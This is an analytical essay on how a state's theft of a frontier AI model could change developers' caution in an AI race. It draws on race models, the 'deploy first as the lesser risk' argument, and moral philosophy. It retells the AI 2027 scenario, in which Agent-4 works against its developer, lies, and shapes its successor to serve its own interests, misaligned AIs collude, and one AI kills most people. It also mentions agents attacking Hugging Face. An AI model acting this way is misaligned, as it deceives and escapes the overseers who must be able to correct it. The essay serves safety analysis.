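The first Soviet bomb test pushed Truman towards the hydrogen bomb because it shrank the American lead. Researchers have since built mathematical models, several of them about AI, of how a shrinking lead affects the care that competitors take. The probabilities these models produce depend heavily on the chosen inputs, so they aren't forecasts of what a real theft would do. The mathematical models are more useful for working out when a copied AI model would make a developer less careful, and when it might slow the race down instead.

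### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

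A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. An enmity of 1 may be less extreme than it sounds, because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

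Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without letting the other team overtake it. If the second team lets the leader win with safety *s*, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the second team needs the higher score, which means setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. It has no reason to overtake as long as

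*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. If it took more care, the second team would cut its precautions and win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other's cuts. The leader still wins, but how careful it is depends on how close the second team is.

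### A theft in the model

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, where 1 is the most capability a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With a lead of 0.6 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the second team is a state that steals the leader's model and thereby cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

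| Lead | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or more | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With milder rivalry (*e* = 0.5), a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety, but a theft that cuts it to 0.1 still raises the risk to 80%. Milder rivalry therefore helps a developer that is comfortably ahead much more than one that has just lost most of its lead. A theft that cuts a lead from 2 to 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer can still take every precaution without falling behind.

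A public leak could also bring in new competitors. The average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five, assuming that *e* = 1, that all teams know each other's capability, and that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The chance rises because the two most capable teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

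### How knowledge of a theft can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, where the maximum is the highest capability either team could have.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, maximum 2 | *e* = 0.5, maximum 1 |
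|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the middle column, a team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning. It has no reason to make a small cut from full safety, because the better chance of winning would be worth no more than the added danger. Teams that know only their own capability set their safety at half of it, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from races between teams with similar capabilities, however strong they are.

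With *e* = 1 and a maximum capability µ of at least 2, the chance of disaster is 4/(3µ²) if teams know only their own capability and (3µ − 1)/(3µ²) if they know both. At µ = 10, that is about 1% and 10%. As capability matters more relative to cutting corners, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close in capability. But public knowledge can be safer when enmity and maximum capability are low, as the last column of the table shows.

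The thief can test the copy to see how good the leader's model is, and a developer that discovers the theft learns that it has a close rival. Armstrong and colleagues didn't discuss theft, but their rules can be applied to the case where only the thief knows about it. The next table again uses *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6, and a theft that cuts the lead to 0.1.

| Situation | Developer's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
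|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.6 | Developer | 40% |
| Theft the developer doesn't notice | 0.6 | Thief, with safety just under 0.5 | About 50% |
| Theft both sides know about | 0.1 | Developer | 90% |
| False alarm | 0.1 | Developer | 90% |

An unnoticed theft adds about 10 points of risk, and one that both sides know about adds 50. In a false alarm, the developer wrongly believes that its lead has shrunk to 0.1 and needlessly drops its precautions, which is the premature push that Yudkowsky warned about.

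The 50% figure assumes that the thief takes as much care as it can while still winning. A thief that didn't know how to make the model safe, or didn't care, could easily do worse. The calculation is therefore a poor argument for hiding thefts from developers, especially since a developer can't fix a security flaw it doesn't know about.

A warning about a dangerous model can also push rivals to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) starts from Anthropic's announcement of its bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. Such an announcement gives a competitor a reason to be careful, but it also reveals that the developer has advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. It could also help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal.

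### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small advantages count for more, and that information about rivals can raise or lower the danger. Two states may relax if they learn they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they learn they are close.

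Their earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the team with the higher score a chance of winning of 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *gap*)), where *gap* is the difference in scores and *m* sets how strongly that difference affects who wins. In the draft's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. At that level, a team that leads by 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a team that leads by 0.5 wins 95% of the time. When *m* is lower, luck matters more and public knowledge makes the race safer.

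A spy who only reads a developer's test results may discover that his country is hopelessly behind, which could calm the race. Stealing the weights is less likely to calm it because the theft also closes the gap, so both sides are more likely to find that they are close.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for luck, in a model of two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. If both pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. If σ is 0.3 and a country that races has the paper's safety level of 0.85, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.6 raises its chance of winning from 88% to 92% by racing against a paused rival. If theft cuts the lead to 0.1, racing raises that chance from 58% to 70%, a gain almost three times as large. But if losing safely is nearly as good as winning, even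 the larger gain may not justify the danger, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

### Harm from the team that loses

In the 2013 model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so it doesn't fit theft well. A state with a copied AI model can attack a power grid or lose control of an agent without winning the race. It also has fewer reasons to be careful because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that push developers towards safe deployment.

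In the 2022 draft by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, overall safety therefore depends partly on the loser. Risk rises as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows from nothing to half, both because losers tend to be weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team takes less care when its own care adds less to overall safety. For example, when *e* = 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, making the loser responsible for a quarter of overall safety lowers both teams' precautions by up to a quarter. Similarly, if a thief is going to run a copied model recklessly anyway, the developer's own precautions could seem hardly worth the delay.

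Stealing a model may also lead a country to use risky AI that it otherwise wouldn't have, because theft is a quick way to catch up with the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that if the rivalry is moderate, or the lagging country isn't very capable, that country uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

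In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, simulated a race in which the leader and the follower can each cause a catastrophe. He took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single leader develops at full speed, so comparisons between his results are more informative than the absolute risks. With a follower racing alongside, the total risk was 80%. Gan then added a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but it raised the total to 97%, because it slowed the leader late in the race, when AI was most powerful, and the follower, which had no such rule, caught up.

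Caution by the leader did not always backfire. A different rule, which limited capabilities research to 5% of the leader's chips and put 25% into safety from the start, cut the total risk to 41%. The effect of caution depended on when it began and how the leader used the freed chips.

### How long the lead stays small

Reducing Δ from 0.6 to 0.1 also assumes that the thief can use most of what it took and that the lead stays small afterwards. But a shortage of chips could limit the thief's use of the model, and the developer's next model could restore the lead in months.

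Gan's paper is one of the few that explicitly include copying. In his model, the follower progresses through its own research and through "diffusion", knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In his calibration, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. He derived that share from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, so it doesn't measure how much China or anyone else copies.

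If research speeds are constant, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ,

where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan didn't model a single large theft, but the formula can show what one would do. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, δ is about 13%. A theft that halved the gap would reduce the catch-up time to about eight months, and one that cut it to a sixth, as in the example of 0.6 and 0.1, would reduce it to just under four. The developer would have that much less time to stop and fix a dangerous model before the thief drew level.

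Gan simulated a lasting reduction in copying, with research speeding up over time. Halving diffusion raised the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months and lowered the chance of catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from letting the leader pause for longer. He didn't include the cost of the security needed to halve diffusion.

Copying alone doesn't keep the follower ahead for long. Once it overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to copy, and in Gan's calibration its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. In one simulation, the follower overtook a leader that had paused for 36 months, but the leader restarted and still finished first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead could still be very useful to the follower. For instance, if it could use its model to cripple the leader's data centres, its slower research would no longer matter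 much.

### Races that continue after the theft

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race ends when one team wins. Real developers release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals do, which gives them more opportunities to cooperate.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the firms hold back in every equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

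The paper doesn't discuss theft, but a successful theft would leave the two sides roughly level. In the paper's cautious equilibrium, firms that are level both pause if AI is only a little ahead of safety research, and both race if it is far ahead. The same theft could therefore lead to a pause early on but a race a year later, when the danger would be so high that a pause long enough to make the firms safe would no longer be worth the lost profit.

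Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model of a race, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Spying might make restraint easier, since a state that can see inside a developer's network has less reason to imagine a secret breakthrough. But a state that inspects a stolen model also has the model, unlike a country that only counts its rival's missiles. Spying also normally informs only the spy, so the developer still doesn't know what the other side has.

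In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can stop only once, permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If the news travels slowly enough, both may continue until disaster. Firms also race until disaster whenever they think their rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, even though both would prefer to stop together. A discovered theft could easily create this distrust, since a government that has just stolen a model will have trouble convincing anyone that it intends to stop.

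Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and monitoring must improve further to restore it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from human players, who chose between safe and unsafe development. They took account of their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. On this evidence, a developer would worry most about a theft that puts the thief ahead. A theft that only narrows the gap could make the thief less desperate, though in the 2013 model it would make the leader less careful. The experiment is only suggestive, because its players had far less at stake than governments do.

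Leaders sometimes give technology away deliberately. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the other side agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build bombs.

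In this model of the race, offering a rival cash works less well than sharing knowledge. A country that received a single large payment could take the money and resume racing. Regular payments fail because the leader would have no reason to continue them once it was far enough ahead, and the other side would foresee this. Shared technology keeps the weaker side close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has to keep its word.

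When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A theft could therefore ruin the bargain by making the gap too small. A theft could conceivably help if the follower had been so far behind that the leader saw no need to bargain, but the thief would already have taken something the leader might have offered, without promising anything in return.

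### Why copying could slow a race

A developer has less reason to rush for a lead it can't keep. Suppose rushing a model costs a company $3 billion in extra chips and staff, and each month ahead of its rivals earns it $500 million. A 12-month lead brings in $6 billion, so the rush pays. If a rival copies the model after four months, the lead brings in only $2 billion, and the company would do better to take its time. The 2013 model of an AI race leaves this effect out because the winner's victory is permanent.

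Gan examined an extreme version in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three competing labs put half their chips into making AI more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to publish its findings immediately, the labs would put only 0.06% of their chips into this research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. They would slow down because no lab could get ahead, and each would have to consider the full danger of all the labs having its discoveries. Removing only the reward for speed, and letting the labs keep their findings private, would lower the risk to 12%.

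Bostrom (2017) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, arguing that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten the competition until no developer could win while using a safety method that caused any delay. The two conclusions are compatible because Bostrom considered a race in which someone can still win by a small margin, whereas in Gan's ideal case there are no margins left. Gan notes that his result weakens if labs publish late or keep some research private, and that he left out foreign rivals.

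A state's theft looks more like Bostrom's case. The thief keeps the copy secret, the developer learns nothing from the thief's work, and other companies get nothing. If a Chinese intelligence service stole OpenAI's best model tomorrow, OpenAI would be just as far ahead of Google and Anthropic as before, and would have the same commercial reasons to hurry. The service probably wouldn't compete for OpenAI's customers either. Distillation and public leaks are the kinds of copying most likely to discourage a company from rushing, because other companies can then sell the copied abilities or give them away, which reduces the commercial reward more.

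The effect on governments could be larger, since they would be racing for a military advantage and a theft takes away much of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that even operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could erase a substantial part of a country's lead, which makes racing a worse investment. The prospect of theft discourages racing most if the country expects it before spending the money, and if a lead of a few weeks is of little use. A government that thought it could disable its rival's AI programme in those few weeks would have the opposite incentive, and might hurry to use its model before anyone could copy it.

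## When deploying first could be the lesser risk

A developer that learns a state has copied its model may decide that rushing to deploy first is responsible, because a careless deployment by the state would be worse. This argument can be right, but only under fairly strict conditions.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described this dilemma in 2022 as the deployment problem. He imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else could deploy something similar. If Magma deploys its AI, the AI may turn out to have dangerous goals of its own, which Karnofsky called action risk. If Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy an equally powerful system, which he called inaction risk. He compared this to a race through a minefield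 in which a single mine endangers all the racers.

Karnofsky mostly recommended that Magma wait until its system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently to help defend against other people's AI. If others were about to do something worse, he could imagine Magma being right to deploy a system that might well cause a catastrophe, but he thought this should be a true last resort. The lesser-risk argument is about these cases, where the developer doesn't yet trust its own model.

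### Five premises

For a copied model, the argument has five premises:

1. The copy exists, and its holder can run it.
2. The holder will deploy it soon.
3. That deployment would be more dangerous than the developer's own.
4. The developer's deployment would prevent or reduce the harm from the copy.
5. No safer option would do as well.

A skilful theft may leave no trace, so a developer that waits for proof of a copy may wait too long. But one that treats theft as certain will rush to deploy after every false alarm. It also matters which model the state has, because a copy of last year's model is a poor reason to rush out this year's, which may be far more dangerous.

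A state that has copied a model has some reason to use it soon, before other developers catch up. But the state might prefer to use the model quietly for spying, or might fear losing control of it. If the state also needs a year to get the model working on its own chips, the developer has that year to make its own version safer.

A thief's deployment would plausibly be more dangerous than the developer's, since the thief wouldn't have the developer's filters, monitoring or knowledge of the model's faults. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026). "Carefully preventing" is too generous, since the same essay discusses the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and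 acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The risk depends on the size of the deployment as well as the care taken. A fault has far more chances to do harm when a company sells a model to hundreds of millions of people than when an agency runs a few hundred instances. The developer may also be deciding whether to deploy a newer, more powerful model than the one the state copied, and deploying it carefully could still be more dangerous than deploying the old one carelessly.

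Even if the copy-holder is much more reckless than the developer, deploying first helps only if it reduces the harm the copy does. The best evidence that it can comes from cybersecurity, where Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix bugs before attackers could exploit them. Karnofsky suggested that safe AI could also spot signs that a dangerous system was active and warn people. He also thought a dangerous system would have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with equally capable safe systems.

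But he worried that attack might be so much easier than defence that dangerous AI would do catastrophic damage even if safe AI had several times its resources. If a state used a copied model to help design a virus, the developer's chatbot would not stop the virus from spreading. Defences also take time to reach people, as when users were slow to install Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue.

Many versions of the argument are about staying ahead of China rather than preventing a particular harm. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in a leading model would turn into military domination. He thinks what matters is a specific gap, such as China being able to use AI to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or recover from. A developer that wants to deploy early should be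 able to say which gap its deployment would close.

Deploying early could make the copy-holder more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent.

The developer also has to rule out safer options. It could let defenders use the model privately, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, tell the state holding the copy about a dangerous fault, or ask its own government to negotiate. Herbert York argued that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, which suggests that people in a hurry may overlook such options. But the other state could deploy its copy before negotiations finish, and no government can easily verify that a rival has stopped a secret project.

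### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *a* be the chance that the developer's deployment causes a catastrophe, and *b* the chance that the copy causes one if the developer waits. Let *k* be the share of *b* that the developer's deployment removes. If the two risks are independent, the total risk after deploying is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *k*)*b*).

The risk of waiting is *b*, so deploying is safer only if

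*a* < *kb* / (1 − (1 − *k*)*b*).

The table gives the highest risk the developer's own model could carry before waiting became the better choice.

| Share of the copy's risk that deploying removes (*k*) | Limit on *a* if *b* = 5% | Limit on *a* if *b* = 20% | Limit on *a* if *b* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

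A rival's recklessness does not by itself justify deploying first. If the developer's deployment has no effect on the danger from the copy, then *k* = 0 and the limit on *a* is zero, even if the copy has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If deploying provokes the copy-holder into taking more risks, *k* is negative, and releasing even a perfectly safe model makes things worse.

The value of *b* depends on the first two premises. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a usable copy exists, a 50% chance that its holder would deploy it soon, and a 40% chance that this would end in catastrophe. Then *b* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. With *k* = 0.5, the developer should accept a risk of at most about 5% from its own model. If it treated the theft and the deployment as certain, it would put *b* at 40% and accept a risk of up to 25%.

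The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A developer that risks losing control of a very powerful model to prevent a blackout can't justify this just by showing that the blackout is more likely.

### When both models have the same fault

A stolen copy has the same weights as the original, so the two risks are unlikely to be independent. Suppose *a* = 15%, *b* = 20% and *k* = 0. If the risks are independent, deploying raises the total risk from 20% to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. But if the same fault causes both, the total stays at 20%, because whenever the developer's model would cause a catastrophe, the copy would have caused one anyway.

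A shared fault therefore reduces the risk that the developer adds, which supports the argument that deploying first is the lesser risk, but it also makes the developer's model a poor defence against the copy. Suppose the developer's model, when it works properly, can prevent half of the catastrophes the copy would otherwise cause. In 100 cases, the copy would cause 20 catastrophes. The developer's model has the same fault in 15 of those 20 cases and works properly in only five. It prevents half of the catastrophes in those five, so the total risk falls only from 20% to 17.5%.

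This calculation also assumes that the copy-holder is certain to run the copy. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance it does, and a 40% chance that the copy then causes a catastrophe. Then *b* is still 20%, but if the developer waits and the copy-holder never runs the model, nobody triggers the fault. Deploying with *k* = 0 would now raise the total to 27.5%. A developer can therefore be sure that its model's fault will come out anyway only if it is sure that somebody else will run the model.

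*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives an example in which the safer of two firms should often let the other go first. The first firm has a 10% chance of building an aligned system, and the second has a 4% chance. More than half the time, the first firm's tests lower its estimate that its own system is aligned to below 4%, and it should then prefer the second firm's system. Suppose, for instance, that an aligned system passes the test 90% of the time and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. The first firm's system then fails 82% of the time, and after a failure it has only about a 1% chance of being aligned.

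According to the reply, agreements to deploy whichever system is most aligned could be very valuable. But if the second firm had stolen the first firm's weights, a failed test of the first firm's model would count equally against the stolen copy. The first firm would then have no reason to step aside, but it would have a strong reason to share the result. A distilled model has different weights, so the original's failed test is weaker evidence about it.

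### "If I don't, someone else will"

When the faults overlap completely and *k* = 0, the risk is 20% whether or not the developer deploys. The developer could then say that its choice makes no difference, an excuse philosophers have debated for decades.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but believes it will go ahead just as well without him. Glover, who was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, pointed out that such a choice can have side effects the scientist has not considered. If he refuses, for example, others may find it easier to refuse too. Similarly, a developer that holds back a dangerous model may make it easier for its competitors to do the same, while releasing it may make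 their caution look pointless.

Bernard Williams described an even closer case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. George could therefore do some good by taking the job and working slowly, which is a small-scale version of the lesser-risk argument. Williams objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions. On this view, a developer can't just choose the option with the lowest combined risk from itself and the thief, because it would itself cause any catastrophe that followed from its own deployment.

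In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that each still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm someone. Two developers are in much the same position if each releases a dangerous model and justifies it by pointing to the other's release.

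But Parfit thought it can matter that a harm is inevitable. In another of his cases, someone has already given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it. The important differences are that the man will soon die anyway, the second person had no part in causing that, and the act saves someone. For similar reasoning to support a developer deploying first, the state that copied the model must really be going to deploy it, and the developer's own deployment must really protect people.

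A developer whose weak security allowed the theft helped cause the danger. That doesn't change the probabilities, and deploying might still be the least bad choice by then. But it would be odd for a company to neglect its security and then treat the resulting theft as a reason for others to accept more risk from its own deployment.

### What waiting can buy

So far the developer's risk has been fixed, but it should fall if the developer delays deployment and spends the time on safety. Suppose the copy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next six months and another 10% in the six months after that. The developer's model has a 9% chance of causing one if deployed now, but only 2% after six more months of work. Once deployed, the developer's model halves the remaining risk from the copy.

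| Developer's choice | Total risk over the year |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 17.9% |
| Wait six months, then deploy | 16.2% |
| Never deploy | 19.0% |

Deploying now is better than never deploying, but waiting six months is better still. A company that compares only "now" with "never" would overlook the option of waiting. This ranking depends on how much the work done in those six months reduces the developer's risk. If it reduced that risk only to 5%, waiting would give a total risk of 18.8%, and deploying now would be the best choice.

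Amodei writes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He didn't think so in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. By 2026 he considered the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

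But Amodei also thinks that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, according to Bauschard. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, as they have been on average since 2023, those companies could slow down by about seven months, not the year or two he wants. This is presumably one reason his plan also calls for coordination with authoritarian governments. Under his rule, a theft that cut the lead to two months would also cut the time for extra safety work to two months, even if the thief hadn't yet used the model.

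### The choice in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a choice is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. China's leaders want OpenBrain's weights but think they may get only one chance to steal them, so they debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

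In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model file from each of roughly 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, but it is progressing only half as fast, mainly because it has fewer chips.

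In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, an older and weaker model. But the evidence is circumstantial, and those who want to keep using Agent-4 point out that DeepCent is just two months behind. In October the decision goes to a committee of company and government representatives. They are deciding only on internal deployment, since OpenBrain has never offered Agent-4 to the public.

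Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, negotiate a peace treaty that is really a deal between the two AIs. The AI they create to enforce it kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

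In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a weaker model whose reasoning they can read. As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead by December. But the government has taken over the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, and by February 2028 the company is ahead again with a safer model. DeepCent never slows down and ends up with a misaligned AI, which makes a deal with OpenBrain's much stronger one. People survive, though a small committee has enormous power.

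In the story, the copy exists and DeepCent uses it, but the other three premises of the lesser-risk argument are false. Agent-4 is more dangerous than anything DeepCent has at that point. Continuing to use Agent-4 doesn't protect anyone from DeepCent's AI, because the two countries' AIs eventually cooperate. There is also a safer option. In the race ending, a frightened Chinese leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

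The two-month gap was also a weaker reason to hurry than it seemed. OpenBrain's AI made its algorithmic research 10 times faster than normal in June and 25 times faster by August, so the company would make between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress in two months. DeepCent, working at 10 times normal speed, would need two to five months to match that, or somewhat less as its own AI improved. The committee could have stopped for several weeks to investigate Agent-4 without losing the lead.

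This scenario shows how the argument can fail, but not how likely that is, since the writers chose what happened. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, including misalignment and government involvement, but had to fill in many details that were individually unlikely. The slowdown ending also depends on researchers finding a way to align a powerful model within about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they consider slowing down the better choice, but that they don't recommend either ending.

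*AI 2027* can also leave readers with the opposite lesson. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. China doesn't pause in either ending of the scenario, but Americans still fare much better in the one where the vote is to slow down.

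AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026), a variant of the scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. That seems closer to the real industry, in which several companies compete for the lead. It also makes the copy less relevant to the decision, because OpenBrain would lose its lead to an American company before a Chinese company two months behind could overtake it. OpenBrain might still feel pressure to hurry, but it couldn't honestly attribute all of that pressure to the theft.

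### How the forecasts changed

The title of AI 2027 has led many readers to treat 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineers was 2030. In July 2025 the team corrected their model of AI progress, which moved its median for this milestone about a year and a half later.

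Newspapers reported later changes to the forecasts as a retreat. In January 2026, the team replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several of these articles contained substantial errors. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

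These revisions change when a committee might face such a choice, but not whether deploying would be the lesser risk. That depends more on the team's view of the safer options. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In the plan, the world spends a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the benefits, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

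If such a deal is achievable, it is much harder to defend the claim that no safer option would do as well. But a deal that takes years to negotiate doesn't help a developer that discovers a theft tomorrow, and inspectors might miss a stolen copy kept in secret.

### Who makes the estimates

The developer usually estimates *a*, *b* and *k* itself, and it has a lot to gain from estimates that favor deploying. Deploying brings in customers and prestige, while waiting may bring no visible benefit. Karnofsky warned that a company could easily convince itself that its systems were safer than others' and that it should go ahead. He therefore wanted a high bar for deploying a dangerous system to pre-empt someone else.

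The problem would remain even if every company were honest. The first company to deploy would probably be the one with the most mistaken estimates, because of the unilateralist's curse. A company that is more convinced than its competitors of the need to deploy should take that as a reason to check its estimates.

A company may also exaggerate how much its rivals pressure it to deploy early. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right that many developers don't want to slow down, some who cite a foreign copy as their reason for deploying early would have done so without one. He was working at Anthropic by then, so he knew one of these companies from the inside but also had a stake in how people judged it.

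A state that has stolen an American model can use the same argument. It may believe that the Americans are reckless and about to deploy a more powerful model, and that running the copy now is the only way to protect itself. The American incidents of 2026 would give it some evidence.

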